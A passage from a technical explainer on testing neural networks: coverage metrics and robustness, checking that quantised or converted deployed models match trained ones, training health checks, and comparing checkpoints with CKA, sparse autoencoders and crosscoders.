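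Neuron coverage alone added only 15 texts. Even if the 10,000 texts were independent, two runs would typically differ by about 50 by chance, so this is no evidence that neuron coverage helped. The gains from the other two criteria are too large to dismiss as chance variation of this size.

But it isn't clear that coverage caused these gains. Ren and colleagues describe the baseline as random changes to the initial texts, whereas the guided search makes further changes to texts that return to the queue. A text with several changes is more likely to end up in a different class than a text with one, whatever the reason it stayed in the queue. Combining three criteria also gives a text more ways to return to the queue, which is consistent with the larger gain. A stricter baseline would return the same number of texts to the queue at random. If the guided search still did better, the difference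 would be due to coverage.

The program keeps the same correct answer after each change, but changing a tense can change what a sentence implies. If the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, some of the 2,045 texts counted as errors may have a new correct answer, which the model gave.

Ren and colleagues also tested two tasks in which models write text, using BLEU, a score for how closely the output matches a reference text. BLEU fell by 7.11% with random changes, by 7.56% to 7.94% with a single criterion, and by 10.65% with all three. The pattern is the same as for classification, and the same question about the baseline applies.

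Results from image networks also vary with the criterion and the search. NLC helped Yuan and colleagues find errors, but the coverage term in DeepXplore slightly reduced the number of disagreements found. Many other studies don't show whether coverage helps because they don't isolate its effect. Guo and colleagues list 36 studies that report the number or share of inputs their method generated, often counting only those that revealed errors. They list only eight that examined the effect of the coverage guidance itself. Nine looked at the diversity of the errors, which matters because a thousand adversarial examples may all exploit the same weakness.

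### Coverage and robustness

In *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019) used 100 image classifiers to check whether a network tested to high coverage is more robust, and whether retraining it on the tests added to raise coverage makes it more robust.

The researchers trained 25 networks from the LeNet, VGG, ResNet and GoogLeNet families, 14 on handwritten digits and 11 on CIFAR-10. They then attacked each network in three ways and retrained it separately on the adversarial examples from each attack, which produced 75 more networks. The study took over 6,100 hours of GPU time.

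Exact robustness is impractical to calculate for networks of this size, so Dong and colleagues used two estimates. The CLEVER score estimates how much an input can change before the predicted class might change, so a higher score indicates a more robust network. The Lipschitz constant limits how much a change in the input can grow on its way to the output, so a lower value is better. For a fully connected layer, the constant is the largest sum of absolute incoming weights for any neuron. For a simple network, multiplying the constants of all the layers gives the network's value.

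In the example network, h3 and h4 each have two incoming weights of size 1, so the hidden layer has a Lipschitz constant of 2. The output y = h1 − h2 also has a constant of 2, and the product is 4. If each input changes by at most 0.1, y can therefore change by at most 0.4. The actual maximum is 0.2, because h3 and h4 don't affect y. Since the Lipschitz constant gives an upper limit that can be loose, a lack of correlation with it is weaker evidence than a lack of correlation with robustness itself.

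To compare coverage with these estimates, the study used Kendall's rank correlation:

τ = (pairs of networks that both measures rank the same way − pairs that they rank in opposite ways) ÷ (all pairs)

Neuron coverage correlated negatively with the CLEVER scores, at between −0.16 and −0.29. Leaving ties aside, in 58% to 65% of pairs of networks, the one with higher coverage was less robust. Neuron coverage did not correlate significantly with the Lipschitz constant. The only positive correlation between coverage and robustness was a weak one, between strong activation coverage and the CLEVER score on CIFAR-10.

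This result is weaker evidence about test suites than the study's title suggests. For each dataset, Dong and colleagues measured every network's coverage on the same test images, so any difference in coverage came from the networks.

Measurements by Li and colleagues show how large such differences can be. The group tested three LeNets on handwritten digits, and four VGGs and three ResNets on CIFAR-10. The table gives neuron coverage for the shallowest and deepest network in each family, with the same test set used for every network on a given dataset.

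| Network | Threshold 0.45 | Threshold 0.75 | Threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, 5 layers | 35.7% | 23.8% | 23.8% |
| LeNet, 7 layers | 77.1% | 67.1% | 64.3% |
| VGG, 11 layers | 82.5% | 48.2% | 21.3% |
| VGG, 19 layers | 77.1% | 41.5% | 17.1% |
| ResNet, 21 layers | 97.3% | 75.4% | 43.1% |
| ResNet, 54 layers | 98.0% | 58.9% | 20.4% |

Among the LeNets, the deeper network has much higher coverage at every threshold. Among the VGGs, the deeper network has lower coverage, and among the ResNets, which network has higher coverage depends on the threshold. Li and colleagues state in one of their summaries that neuron coverage decreases with depth, but their own figures for LeNet show the opposite. They didn't measure faults or robustness, so the study can't show whether any of these differences matter. Still, the differences mean that a tester can't set one coverage target for all networks.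 At a threshold of 0.75, the seven-layer LeNet would meet a target of 60% and every VGG would miss it, even though the VGGs also ran on a complete test set.

In their second experiment, Dong and colleagues calculated, for each retrained network, how much the adversarial examples had raised coverage and how much robustness had changed. The two were not positively correlated for any of the criteria. The only significant correlation was negative, between top-k coverage and the CLEVER scores on CIFAR-10.

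Dong and colleagues tentatively offer two explanations. First, the criteria may be too coarse to distinguish robust networks from fragile ones. They cite research that found adversarial examples spread throughout the regions that coverage criteria define, which would mean that reaching a new region would not make finding one especially likely. Second, retraining is unlike fixing a bug. A programmer who corrects one line leaves the rest of the program alone, while retraining can change every weight and may in effect produce a new network.

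Some other measures did better. On CIFAR-10, improvement in robustness correlated moderately with how well retraining preserved the original network's accuracy and with how many of its errors retraining corrected. These correlations differed on handwritten digits, and the GoogLeNet family often showed the opposite pattern to LeNet and VGG. The finding of limited correlation is therefore well supported for these image classifiers, but it can't be assumed to hold for neural networks in general.

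### Coverage as a measure of variety

In the first of two tests of whether coverage reflects variety, Ren and colleagues compared 5,000 original texts with two sets of near copies. They made one set of 5,000 by slightly altering a small share of the originals many times, and a larger set in the same way. They expected coverage to be highest for the original texts and lowest for the smaller set of copies. The design follows Yuan and colleagues. Kim and colleagues have questioned whether such a ranking is beyond dispute, but it's hard to deny that thousands of different texts are more varied than many versions of a few.

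On classification tasks, coverage matched the expected order in 26 of 33 configurations. Three numbers can fall in six orders, so random values would match in five or six of the 33. For example, Llama-2's boundary coverage was 45.0% for the original texts, 36.2% for the larger set of copies and 26.3% for the smaller one. Strong activation and causality-aware coverage also matched the expected order on all three models.

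Most of the failures have simple causes. At a threshold of 0.25, every set gave BERT 100% neuron coverage, so the measure couldn't rank the sets. NLC and its variant NLC+, which skips inputs that would lower the score, matched in only three of their six configurations. On tasks where models write text, coverage matched in another 18 of 22 configurations. Ren and colleagues report a total of 44 out of 56, but their tables contain 55 configurations.

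The second experiment tested the balance of categories by comparing 2,500 texts from one class, 5,000 texts from the same class, and 2,500 texts from each of two classes. Coverage rose in that order in 30 of 33 configurations. For Llama-2, doubling the number of texts from one class raised boundary coverage only from 31.3% to 32.7%, while splitting the 5,000 texts evenly between two classes raised it to 45.0%.

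These are good results, but the tests were easy because they compared suites containing two classes with suites containing only one, the largest imbalance possible. A tester is more likely to face a 60/40 split between two classes, and the experiment doesn't show whether coverage would detect that.

This evidence is the main argument for keeping coverage. Ren and colleagues recommend coverage as a complement to other measures and suggest using it to choose which texts people should label when they can't label them all. Coverage is attractive here because it doesn't require labels and reflects differences the network responds to, which comparing words or pixels might miss. The suggestion is reasonable, but they didn't test it, and a tester who already has the labels can count the classes instead. Guo and colleagues note that current coverage measures are often less effective for selecting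 tests than alternatives such as the network's uncertainty. They propose combining coverage with information about classes and likely errors.

Testers can use coverage as one of several measures of variety if they compare suites of the same size on the same network with the same settings. A suite that scores 26% where a similar one scores 45% may consist largely of near copies, which is easy to check. The comparison becomes less reliable once people try to maximize the score. Adding 5,000 noisy copies raised the boundary coverage of decoder models by 21.6 points on average, while replacing half of a one-class suite with a second class raised it by 12.3 points on Llama-2. The two changes aren't fully comparable, because the first also doubled the size of the suite. But a team with a coverage target could meet it by adding copies with typos and not notice that the suite lacked a whole class.

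## Checking that the deployed model is the trained model

Several of the steps that turn a trained model into a deployed one can change its answers. Identical coverage before and after conversion doesn't rule this out, because two versions of the example network can have the same coverage and give opposite answers. A better check is to compare the files first, then the outputs, then the activations.

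### From the trained model to the deployed model

*Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes the conversion steps for aircraft systems. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Daedalean, a company that builds flight control software, wrote the report together.

The engineer first exports the network by removing the parts used only in training, switching layers such as dropout to prediction mode, and saving the result in a format that other software can read, such as ONNX. The receiving software then replaces each operation with its own version. The two versions may handle the edges of an image differently, or the same setting may have a different meaning in each.

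Operator fusion merges several operations into one, so the chip doesn't have to write every intermediate result to memory. A compiler translates the network into instructions for the target chip and often picks the fastest of several ways to carry out each operation. In exact arithmetic these steps leave the function unchanged, but in practice they can change the rounding. Pruning removes weights that contribute little, which changes the function, and engineers usually train the network further afterwards.

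Quantisation stores numbers with fewer bits, most often 8 instead of 32:

code = round(x ÷ s) − z, where s = (β − α) ÷ (2ⁿ − 1)

Here n is the number of bits, α and β are the lowest and highest values that the codes must represent, and z shifts the codes to fit the available integers. The software recovers an approximate value as s × (code + z). Static quantisation fixes the ranges of the activations in advance by running a calibration set of inputs through the network. Dynamic quantisation computes them for each input, which takes more time. Quantisation-aware training simulates the rounding during training so that the weights can adapt to it.

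Suppose a converter stores h1 and h2 of the example network as 8-bit codes, with z = 0 and inputs A to D as the calibration set. The activations of h1 range from 0 to 2, so s is 2/255. An activation of 1 becomes 127.5, which rounds to 128 and decodes to 1.0039. The activations of h2 range from 0 to 1, so an activation of 1 decodes to exactly 1. For input C, y changes from 1 − 1 = 0 to 1.0039 − 1 = 0.0039, so C moves from class 0 to class 1. A, B and D keep their classes because their outputs are further from zero.

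The calibration set can cause larger errors. The input (2, 3) gives h2 an activation of 3, which the converter cuts to 1 because no calibration input activated h2 above 1. The output becomes 2 − 1 = 1 instead of −1, and the class changes from 0 to 1.

### The W-shaped process

Engineers traditionally draw the development of an aircraft system as a V, with requirements and design on the way down and verification on the way up. EASA and Daedalean extended the V to a W for machine learning:

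1. Set the requirements for the system and its machine learning component.
2. Collect and prepare the data.
3. Choose the metrics and candidate architectures, and set up the training environment.
4. Train the model.
5. Verify the trained model on test data.
6. Implement it on the target software and hardware.
7. Verify the deployed model, which EASA calls the inference model.
8. Check independently that the team used the data correctly, then verify the system against its requirements.

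The trained model and the deployed model therefore each have a verification step of their own. To carry a result over from one to the other, the engineer has to show that they are close enough, and Cima and colleagues list three conditions, from strongest to weakest:

- The two models give the same output for every possible input.
- Their outputs differ by less than a stated tolerance ε for every possible input.
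- Their outputs are equal or close on average over the inputs that the system will meet in use.

The strongest condition is exact equality, under which everything the engineer has established about the trained model also holds for the deployed one. But adding numbers in a different order can change the rounding and break this equality, and equality may be hard to show after pruning. Cima and colleagues therefore suggest measuring performance directly on the deployed model. Statistical guarantees about unseen data usually depend on the type of model, the data and the measured error, not on how the weights were obtained, so engineers can derive them for the deployed model without proving that it is the same as the trained one. But aircraft hardware may process large datasets slowly, and the link to the training results becomes less direct. Cima and colleagues still want engineers to analyse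 any differences between the two models.

Issue 02 of EASA's *Concept Paper* on machine learning (March 2024) turns this into objectives for applicants. An optimisation counts as implementation only if it leaves the model's behaviour and performance unchanged, and any other goes back to the training stage for verification. The applicant states the expected tolerances, verifies that no conversion has adversely altered the model's defined properties, runs the test set on the deployed model and explains any difference in the results. The applicant also assesses differences between the training and verification platforms, unless all verification is done on the target hardware.

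The concept paper is guidance and not yet law. EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 03 in June and took comments until 12 August. As of September 2026, the agency had not yet responded to comments on its first proposed AI regulations, published in November 2025, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*.

### Comparing files with a hash

If no step should have altered the model file after training, an engineer can check that it is unchanged with a cryptographic hash. SHA-256, for example, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number. Changing a single weight almost certainly gives a different number, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same one. The engineer records the hash when training ends and computes it again on the machine that makes predictions. This check would expose the converter fault in h4, even though that fault changes no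 training input's class.

Two files can hold the same model and have different hashes, because saving the same weights in another format, or with a new date in the file, changes the hash. After a conversion, the engineer should record the hashes of both the trained and the converted file, along with the converter's version, its settings and the calibration inputs. Anyone can then check that a device still runs the file the testers approved.

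A matching hash confirms that the file is unchanged, but different processors can still produce different predictions from it. In *Is INT8 Portable?*, Shin (2026) ran one 8-bit ResNet-50 file, with the same quantisation scales, on several processors and compared the predicted classes for 1,000 images. Pairs of processors that used the same integer routine agreed on all 1,000, while pairs with different routines agreed on only 958 to 965. With the 32-bit version of the model, every pair agreed on all 1,000. Integer sums are exact, so Shin attributes the differences to the next step, in which each routine rescales and rounds the sum in its own way.

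A Qualcomm chip in the same study ignored the scales in the file and used its own. Accuracy fell from 75% to 0.5%, but the model compiled and ran without an error message. Shin tested only one unit of each device, so the exact figures may not generalise, but this case shows that engineers can't rely on the hash alone.

### Comparing decisions on a fixed set

The next check is to run a fixed set of inputs through both models and count how often their predicted classes differ. Teams often compare only accuracy, which can stay the same while many individual predictions change. In *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*, Rane (2026) converted four image classifiers and one text classifier from PyTorch with four widely used tools, following each tool's documentation, and compared every predicted class with the original model's.

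Each of the 34 conversions that kept strict 32-bit arithmetic reproduced every decision on 7,854 images or 1,938 sentences, but the 8-bit conversions did not. The table shows some of the image results. DeiT tiny is a small transformer, and EfficientNet B0 is a compact convolutional network.

| Network | Tool | Decisions changed | Accuracy change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | LiteRT | 2.42% | −0.42 |
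| ResNet-50 | ONNX Runtime | 4.07% | −0.15 |
| ResNet-50 | TensorRT | 8.11% | −1.86 |
| DeiT tiny | LiteRT | 3.65% | −0.06 |
| EfficientNet B0 | ExecuTorch | 16.97% | −9.33 |
| EfficientNet B0 | TensorRT | 98.13% | −84.25 |

An accuracy check would catch both EfficientNet conversions, but it would probably miss the changes in the ONNX Runtime version of ResNet-50. That version corrected 102 of the original model's errors and introduced 114 new ones, so it classified only 12 fewer images correctly. It changed about 320 decisions in all, so roughly 104 images went from one wrong class to another, which doesn't affect accuracy. *HiFA4* (2026), which presents a 4-bit method for language models, recommends counting newly wrong answers separately for this reason.

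The calibration set mattered about as much as the conversion itself. Two ONNX Runtime versions of ResNet-50, calibrated on different sets of 256 images, disagreed on 3.44% of decisions. An engineer who repeats a conversion with new calibration images therefore has a new model to check. Even TensorRT's default 32-bit mode, which allows a less precise format called TF32, changed 9 of 7,854 decisions on one small network.

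When 8-bit conversion barely reduced accuracy, most of the decisions it changed were close calls, like input C in the example network. On DeiT tiny, 84% of the decisions that LiteRT changed were in the tenth of images with the smallest gap between the two most likely classes. Rane used this to build a check that needs little computation. It selects the 200 of 2,000 spare training inputs with the smallest gap according to the original model, and flags a conversion if the decision on any of them changes. The check flagged all 46 conversions that had changed at least 0.5% of decisions on the full set. With 200 random inputs instead, it missed 2 of the 40 image conversions and 2 of the 6 text conversions.

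The close calls are a sensible addition to any reference set, though the evidence that they catch more faulty conversions than random inputs is thin because there were so few misses. They can't replace random inputs, because decisions change far more often on close calls than on ordinary inputs. If the two models agree on all n random inputs, the engineer can be 95% confident that the true rate of disagreement is below 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is 1.5% for 200 inputs and 0.04% for 7,854.

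Language models show the same pattern. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) examined quantised reward models, which score the answers of other models. In one case, 4-bit storage changed accuracy by only 0.03 points but changed 119 of 2,985 decisions, 60 for the worse and 59 for the better. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) cites TurinTech's measurements of a model with 27 billion weights. An 8-bit version matched the original's answer in 98.8% to 99.0% of 2,000 decisions, and a 4-bit version did so in 96.9%.

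### How much a model disagrees with itself

To interpret these figures, the engineer needs to know how often the original model gives different answers to the same question. One cause of such differences is the order-dependent rounding described earlier. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, for example, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. Servers process several users' requests together, and *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) explains that the size of the group can change the order in which the chip adds numbers. The same question may therefore get a different answer at a busy time of day, when the group is larger.

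Server load can affect a model's decisions as much as quantisation does. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* cites research in which up to 3.2% of a Qwen3.5 model's decisions changed in vLLM when the number of simultaneous clients rose from one to 64. TurinTech's 4-bit version of a model differed from the original on 3.1% of decisions. The two numbers aren't directly comparable because the models and tasks were different, but an engineer who tested the original on a quiet server and the quantised version on a busy one could easily mistake the effect of load for that of quantisation.

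Number formats with more digits reduce the problem. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size, with the model always choosing the most likely next token. The answers still varied between combinations, but 32-bit arithmetic brought the variation in token probabilities close to zero. Rane's 32-bit classifiers made the same decisions when the batch size, the number of processor threads or the PyTorch version changed. Engineers should therefore run the original model at least twice under the conditions they expect in use, measure how much the runs disagree, and judge a converted model against that level of disagreement.

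Long generated texts are a poor basis for comparison because one different token changes the input for all the tokens after it. *The Integer Alibi* (2026) describes a single-GPU experiment in which replacing one 8-bit routine in vLLM with an equivalent one changed every text the model generated, including all 64 in the largest run. Many of the changed texts may have been as good as the originals. A fairer test gives both models the same text up to each point and compares only the next token they choose.

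### Comparing activations layer by layer

If the outputs differ by more than the original model's own variation, comparing activations can help to locate the cause. The engineer records them from both versions on the same inputs and works from the input towards the output:

1. Choose points that exist in both versions. If the converter has fused a convolution with the ReLU after it, only the ReLU's output is available for comparison.
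2. Turn 8-bit codes back into ordinary numbers. Rane warns that LiteRT's static 8-bit models return codes, which a careless program will read as if they were the values themselves.
3. At each point, calculate the relative difference, which is the size of (deployed − trained) divided by the size of the trained model's activations.
4. Find the first point where it exceeds a tolerance that the engineer stated beforehand, based on repeated runs of the trained model.
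5. Feed the trained model's activations into that layer of the deployed model. If the difference remains, the layer itself is at fault. If it disappears, small errors from earlier layers have added up.

*INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant* (2026) ran two 8-bit image classifiers on two ARM processors that use different instructions for integer arithmetic. On 50 images, all 109 intermediate arrays of one network and all 156 of the other were byte-for-byte identical across the two processors. The 8-bit and 32-bit versions disagreed on 40 of 500 images for one network and 34 for the other, but the disagreements were the same on both processors, so they were caused by quantisation rather than the hardware.

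This seems to contradict Shin, who found disagreements between ARM processors with and without such instructions, but the two studies used different software. Both results can be right if the integer routines in one package all round the same way and those in the other don't. An engineer therefore has to test the actual combination of software and chip.

A conversion fault is often in one place, but the effects of quantisation may be spread across the model. Rane restored one type of operation at a time to full precision in the ONNX Runtime versions of the four image classifiers. Restoring all the types together repaired at least 95.7% of the changed decisions, but restoring a single type never repaired more than 61%. On DeiT tiny, restoring the best single type repaired 55%, and just recalibrating with different images repaired 46%. In a layer-by-layer comparison of such a model, the differences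 will probably grow gradually, with no single layer to fix.

### Why equal coverage proves little

Suppose a faulty conversion changes the example network's output from y = h1 − h2 to y = h2 − h1. A and D move from class 1 to class 0, B moves from class 0 to class 1, and C keeps its class because its output is zero either way. Every hidden activation stays the same, and so does every coverage score that uses only hidden neurons. Counting the output as a neuron doesn't reveal the fault if the test suite is A to D, because the output values are still −1, 0 and 1, although −1 and 1 now come from different inputs. NLC, the covariance-based score, doesn't change either. A team can make the same mistake with a real classifier by attaching the class names to the outputs in the wrong order.

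Coverage can also change when predictions do not. In the earlier example, rescaling h1 by 10 raised the coverage of A and C without changing any prediction. If the engineer compares the new activations with the ranges stored from the original model, h1 also exceeds its training maximum on both inputs, even though both are training inputs. Some conversion tools rescale networks deliberately. For example, SmoothQuant, a method for quantising transformers, shifts scale from activations to weights in a similar way.

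The table compares these two changes with the earlier fault in h4 and with the 8-bit version of h1 and h2. The original network's coverage of A and C at a threshold of 1 is 0/4.

| Change | Coverage of A and C, threshold 1 | Largest change in a hidden activation, A to D | Inputs A to D that keep their class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output reversed | 0/4 | 0 | 1 of 4 |
| −3 in h4 becomes −2.5 | 0/4 | 0.5 | 4 of 4 |
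| h1 rescaled by 10 | 1/4 | 18 | 4 of 4 |
| h1 and h2 stored in 8 bits | 1/4 | 0.0039 | 3 of 4 |

The network that gets three of the four inputs wrong has the same coverage as the original. Coverage rises by the same amount after a harmless rescaling as after a rounding error that changes a decision. Larger activation differences don't necessarily do more damage either, since a difference of 0.0039 changes the class of C and a difference of 18 changes no classifications. Engineers can use activation differences to find where two versions diverge, but they have to check the outputs to learn whether the divergence matters.

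Comparing the coverage of the trained and deployed models saves no work over comparing their activations directly. To calculate coverage for both, the engineer has to record their activations on the same inputs, and subtracting one recording from the other then takes a single line of code. The differences show which neurons changed, on which inputs and by how much, while a coverage score only counts threshold crossings.

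## Finding what training or retraining changed inside the model

Training, unlike conversion, is meant to change a model, so an engineer comparing two checkpoints has to work out what the differences mean. It makes sense to check first that training is working, because a faulty training program usually still produces a model.

### Health checks during training

As Ben Braiek and Khomh explain in *Testing Feedforward Neural Networks Training Programs* (2022), most bugs in training programs don't cause a crash. The program finishes and saves a model that works worse than it should. They collected 155 reports of such bugs and built TheDeepChecker, a tool that checks a network's internal state for symptoms during training.

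One symptom is a dead neuron, which is a ReLU neuron that outputs zero for every input. Training adjusts each weight according to its gradient, which measures how much the error would change if the weight changed slightly. When a ReLU neuron's sum is below zero, a small change in its incoming weights leaves its output at zero, so the gradient is zero and the weights don't change. In the example network, h4 outputs zero for inputs A to D, so training on these four inputs would never change it. Typical causes are a large negative bias, like the −3 in h4, or too high a learning rate (the size of each adjustment). A few dead neurons waste capacity, but a layer full of them can stop the network from learning.

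TheDeepChecker stores the activations from the last ten training steps and takes each neuron's 95th percentile, which it uses instead of the maximum to ignore rare high values. A neuron counts as dead if this percentile is below 0.00001, and the tool flags any layer in which more than half the neurons are dead. The example network's hidden layer would pass because only one of its four neurons is dead.

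Saturation affects activation functions such as tanh, whose output always lies between −1 and 1 and hardly changes near either end. If a neuron's sum is always far from zero, small changes to its weights have almost no effect and it stops learning. TheDeepChecker divides the output range into ten bins and calculates:

saturation score = (sum over bins of the number of outputs in the bin × the absolute value of their average) ÷ (total number of outputs)

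Evenly spread outputs score about 0.5, and a score near 1 (in practice, 0.95) indicates saturation. A neuron that alternates between 0.98 and −0.98 has a saturation score of 0.98, although its average output of 0 doesn't reveal the saturation.

The other two symptoms are vanishing and exploding gradients. The training program calculates gradients from the output back to the input, multiplying by another factor at each layer. With weights of about 1 and the sigmoid activation function, whose slope never exceeds 0.25, ten layers can shrink a gradient to about a millionth of its size. When a gradient vanishes like this, the first layers learn almost nothing. If each layer instead doubles the gradient, ten layers multiply it by 1,024. An exploding gradient like this can make the weights too large for the computer to represent.

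TheDeepChecker flags a layer if its average gradient at least doubles, or at least halves, at each of several consecutive steps. It also compares the size of each update with the size of the weights, to catch layers the first check would miss because their gradients are tiny from the start but steady. Updates are normally about 0.1% to 1% of the size of the weights, and the tool reports a layer if they fall below 0.01% or rise above 10%.

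Ben Braiek and Khomh tested the tool on programs with artificial bugs and on 20 real buggy programs. It covered more kinds of bugs than the built-in rules of Amazon's SageMaker Debugger and detected unstable training more accurately. But a symptom can have several causes, and healthy activations don't show that the network learned the right thing, since a network trained on systematically mislabelled images could pass all of these internal checks.

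### Coverage as a signal of faulty training

Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST) has investigated whether neuron coverage can reveal faults in training programs and training data. Its *Technical Report on Machine Learning Quality Evaluation and Improvement* (fourth English edition, 2024) calculates coverage separately for each input, as the share of neurons in one layer that the input activates. AIST then divides the standard deviation of these values by their mean and uses the ratio as an indicator of possible faults. In the report's example network, at a threshold of 0, inputs A to D activate 2/4, 1/4, 2/4 and 3/4 of the hidden neurons. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.18, so the ratio is 0.35.

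In the first experiment, AIST trained simple networks with a program it believed to be correct and with a copy containing a deliberate bug. With 50 neurons in the middle layer, the two versions were about equally accurate. Coverage alone didn't distinguish them either, because it depends on layer size. A buggy network with 10 neurons and a correct one with 30 both had coverage of about 0.7. The ratio did differ on corrupted images, at 0.0876 for the correct version and 0.2183 for the buggy one, whose predictions on those images were also less certain.

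This is a useful signal because the problem didn't show up in accuracy on ordinary test data. But AIST had a correct version to compare with, which an engineer usually doesn't have. Without that comparison, a ratio of 0.2183 means little. The ratio also doesn't show where in the program the bug is.

In the second experiment, AIST looked for outliers in training data. This is difficult to do with the images themselves, because each has hundreds of pixel values and it isn't clear which measure of distance between images is relevant to the network (Section 5.3 of the report). AIST therefore reduced each image to one number, its coverage in a fully connected layer, and treated images at either end of the distribution as outliers.

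AIST used MNIST, a standard collection of 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits. Coverage ranged from about 0.38 to 0.84, with a mean of 0.60. AIST sorted the training images by coverage and took five overlapping subsets of 40,000. The first left out the 20,000 images at one end, the last left out the 20,000 at the other, and the middle one left out 10,000 at each end. Images of 0 and 6 tended to have low coverage and images of 3 and 8 high coverage, so these cuts removed some digits more than others. AIST therefore made five more subsets by applying the same cuts within each digit. (The report gives the number selected per digit as 400, but it would have to be 4,000 to reach the stated total.)

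The ten models trained on these subsets all got about 96% of the ordinary test images right, with relative differences of at most about 0.6%. To measure robustness, AIST altered the test images in eight ways, for example by adding noise, removing patches or drawing a frame, and recorded how much the predicted probability of the correct digit changed. The models differed by about 10% on this measure, and AIST judged the middle subsets the best choice overall. It concludes that coverage is related to robustness and can be used as a criterion for outliers.

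The evidence for this is weak. None of the ten models was trained on 40,000 randomly chosen images, so the middle subsets may have done well only because they resembled the full dataset more than the lopsided subsets did. Only one model was trained on each subset, so some of the difference could also come from the randomness of training. The model trained on all 60,000 images got 99% of the test images right, compared with 96% for the reduced sets, although AIST's overview states that removing the outliers made models more robust without making them less accurate.

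The experiment also can't show whether the outliers were faulty, because nobody had established which images contained faults. The network classified some images correctly and others incorrectly at similar levels of coverage, so a coverage difference only suggested that something might be unusual. A person would still have to look at the images to identify a fault. A stronger test would be to mislabel some images on purpose and count how many fall at the two ends of the distribution.

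### Comparing two checkpoints

An engineer can compare two checkpoints from the same training run by running the reference set through both and subtracting one set of activations from the other. The same method can be used after fine-tuning, because fine-tuning starts from existing weights and each neuron usually keeps much of its earlier role. Suppose that fine-tuning changes h3 in the example network from ReLU(x1 − x2) to ReLU(x1 − 2·x2). Its activation for D drops from 1 to 0 and its activations for A, B and C stay the same, so the subtraction shows that h3 changed and which kind of input is affected. As with a converted model, the engineer can tell whether the change matters only by checking the outputs.

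Subtraction does not work when two models have been trained independently. Each starts from its own random weights, so there is no reason to expect the tenth neuron in one to compute the same thing as the tenth neuron in the other. AIST notes that swapping neurons within a fully connected layer, along with their connections, preserves the output. In the example network, swapping h1 and h2 changes their activations on input A from 1 and 0 to 0 and 1, but every prediction stays the same. Matching the neurons first helps only partly, because one network may use several neurons to compute what another computes in one.

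Centred kernel alignment (CKA) avoids this problem by comparing relationships between inputs instead of individual neurons. If two layers represent the inputs in a similar way, then inputs that look alike to one should look alike to the other. For each model, the engineer first calculates the similarity of every pair of inputs i and j:

K(i, j) = sum over neurons of (activation for i − the neuron's mean) × (activation for j − the neuron's mean)

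If K holds the similarities in the first model and L those in the second, then:

CKA = (sum over all i and j of K(i, j) × L(i, j)) ÷ √(sum of K(i, j)² × sum of L(i, j)²)

This is the linear version, and its result lies between 0 and 1. The order of the neurons doesn't affect the result, and the two layers can have different numbers of neurons. The table compares the example network's hidden layer on inputs A to D with four altered versions.

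| Change to the hidden layer | CKA with the original | Inputs that keep their class |
|---|---|---|
| h1 and h2 trade places | 1 | 4 of 4 |
| h2 always outputs 0 | 0.965 | 3 of 4 |
| h3 always outputs 0 | 0.958 | 4 of 4 |
| h1 is 10 times larger, and the output formula compensates | 0.884 | 4 of 4 |

Losing h2 changes the prediction for C and losing h3 changes no predictions, yet losing h3 lowers CKA more. CKA drops most after a rescaling that leaves the output the same for every input. CKA mostly reflects the neurons whose activations vary most, which aren't necessarily the ones the prediction depends on.

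A single unusual input can also dominate the result. Suppose one layer consists only of h1 and another only of h2. On inputs A to D their CKA is 0, because the two activations don't vary together. Adding the input (10, 10) raises it to 0.96. Too few inputs also inflate the score. With 1,000 inputs and two layers of 4,096 neurons, even independent random activations would score about 0.80. A corrected version of the formula removes most of this inflation but not the other errors.

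CKA is still useful for finding the layers where two models differ most. A high value doesn't establish that the models behave alike, and even an accurate value doesn't show what changed.

### Why a neuron is a poor unit of meaning

To describe what has changed, an engineer needs units they can interpret. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so neurons can be unsuitable, even though they seem like the natural choice in the example of the red-nosed clown.

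The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network can represent more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of activations. Suppose that a layer has two neurons and has to represent three features of a text:

| Feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| It is about dogs | 1 | 0 |
| It is an invoice | 0 | 1 |
| It is in French | 0.7 | 0.7 |

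Neuron 1 responds both to texts about dogs and to texts in French, so you can't tell from its activation alone which is present. The arrangement works as long as the features rarely occur together, but an invoice for dog food would give activations of (1, 1), which look like a strong signal for French.

A French text can therefore cover neuron 1 even if the test suite contains nothing about dogs. Coverage could also stay the same when retraining gives neuron 1 another meaning, as it does with some conversion faults.

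### Sparse autoencoders and crosscoders

A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to separate these mixed features. It takes the activations of one layer and rewrites them as a sum:

activations ≈ f1·d1 + f2·d2 + … + a constant

Each d is a direction, which is a fixed list of numbers with one entry per neuron, like the rows of the table above. Each f is a number that states how strongly that feature is present in the current input. The autoencoder may learn far more features than the layer has neurons, but training penalizes it for using many at once:

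training loss = (squared error of the sum) + λ × (f1·length of d1 + f2·length of d2 + …)

The weight λ sets the strength of the penalty. Researchers then interpret a feature by looking at the texts or images on which its f is highest. The method depends on the superposition hypothesis being roughly right, and the sum never reproduces the activations exactly.

A crosscoder extends the method to two models. It reads the activations of both for the same input and calculates a single set of strengths f, but it learns two directions for each feature, one per model. If a feature has a long direction in the fine-tuned model and one of length zero in the original, the crosscoder needs it only to describe the fine-tuned model. The standard measure is:

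Δ = ½ × (1 + (length in the fine-tuned model − length in the original) ÷ the longer of the two)

A feature with lengths of 2 and 0.1, for example, has Δ = ½ × (1 + 1.9 ÷ 2) = 0.975. Values near 0.5 indicate a feature both models share, and values above 0.9 indicate one that exists only in the fine-tuned model. Researchers proposed crosscoders for this purpose in 2024 and interpreted features with Δ near 1 as concepts the model had learned in fine-tuning.

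### False new features

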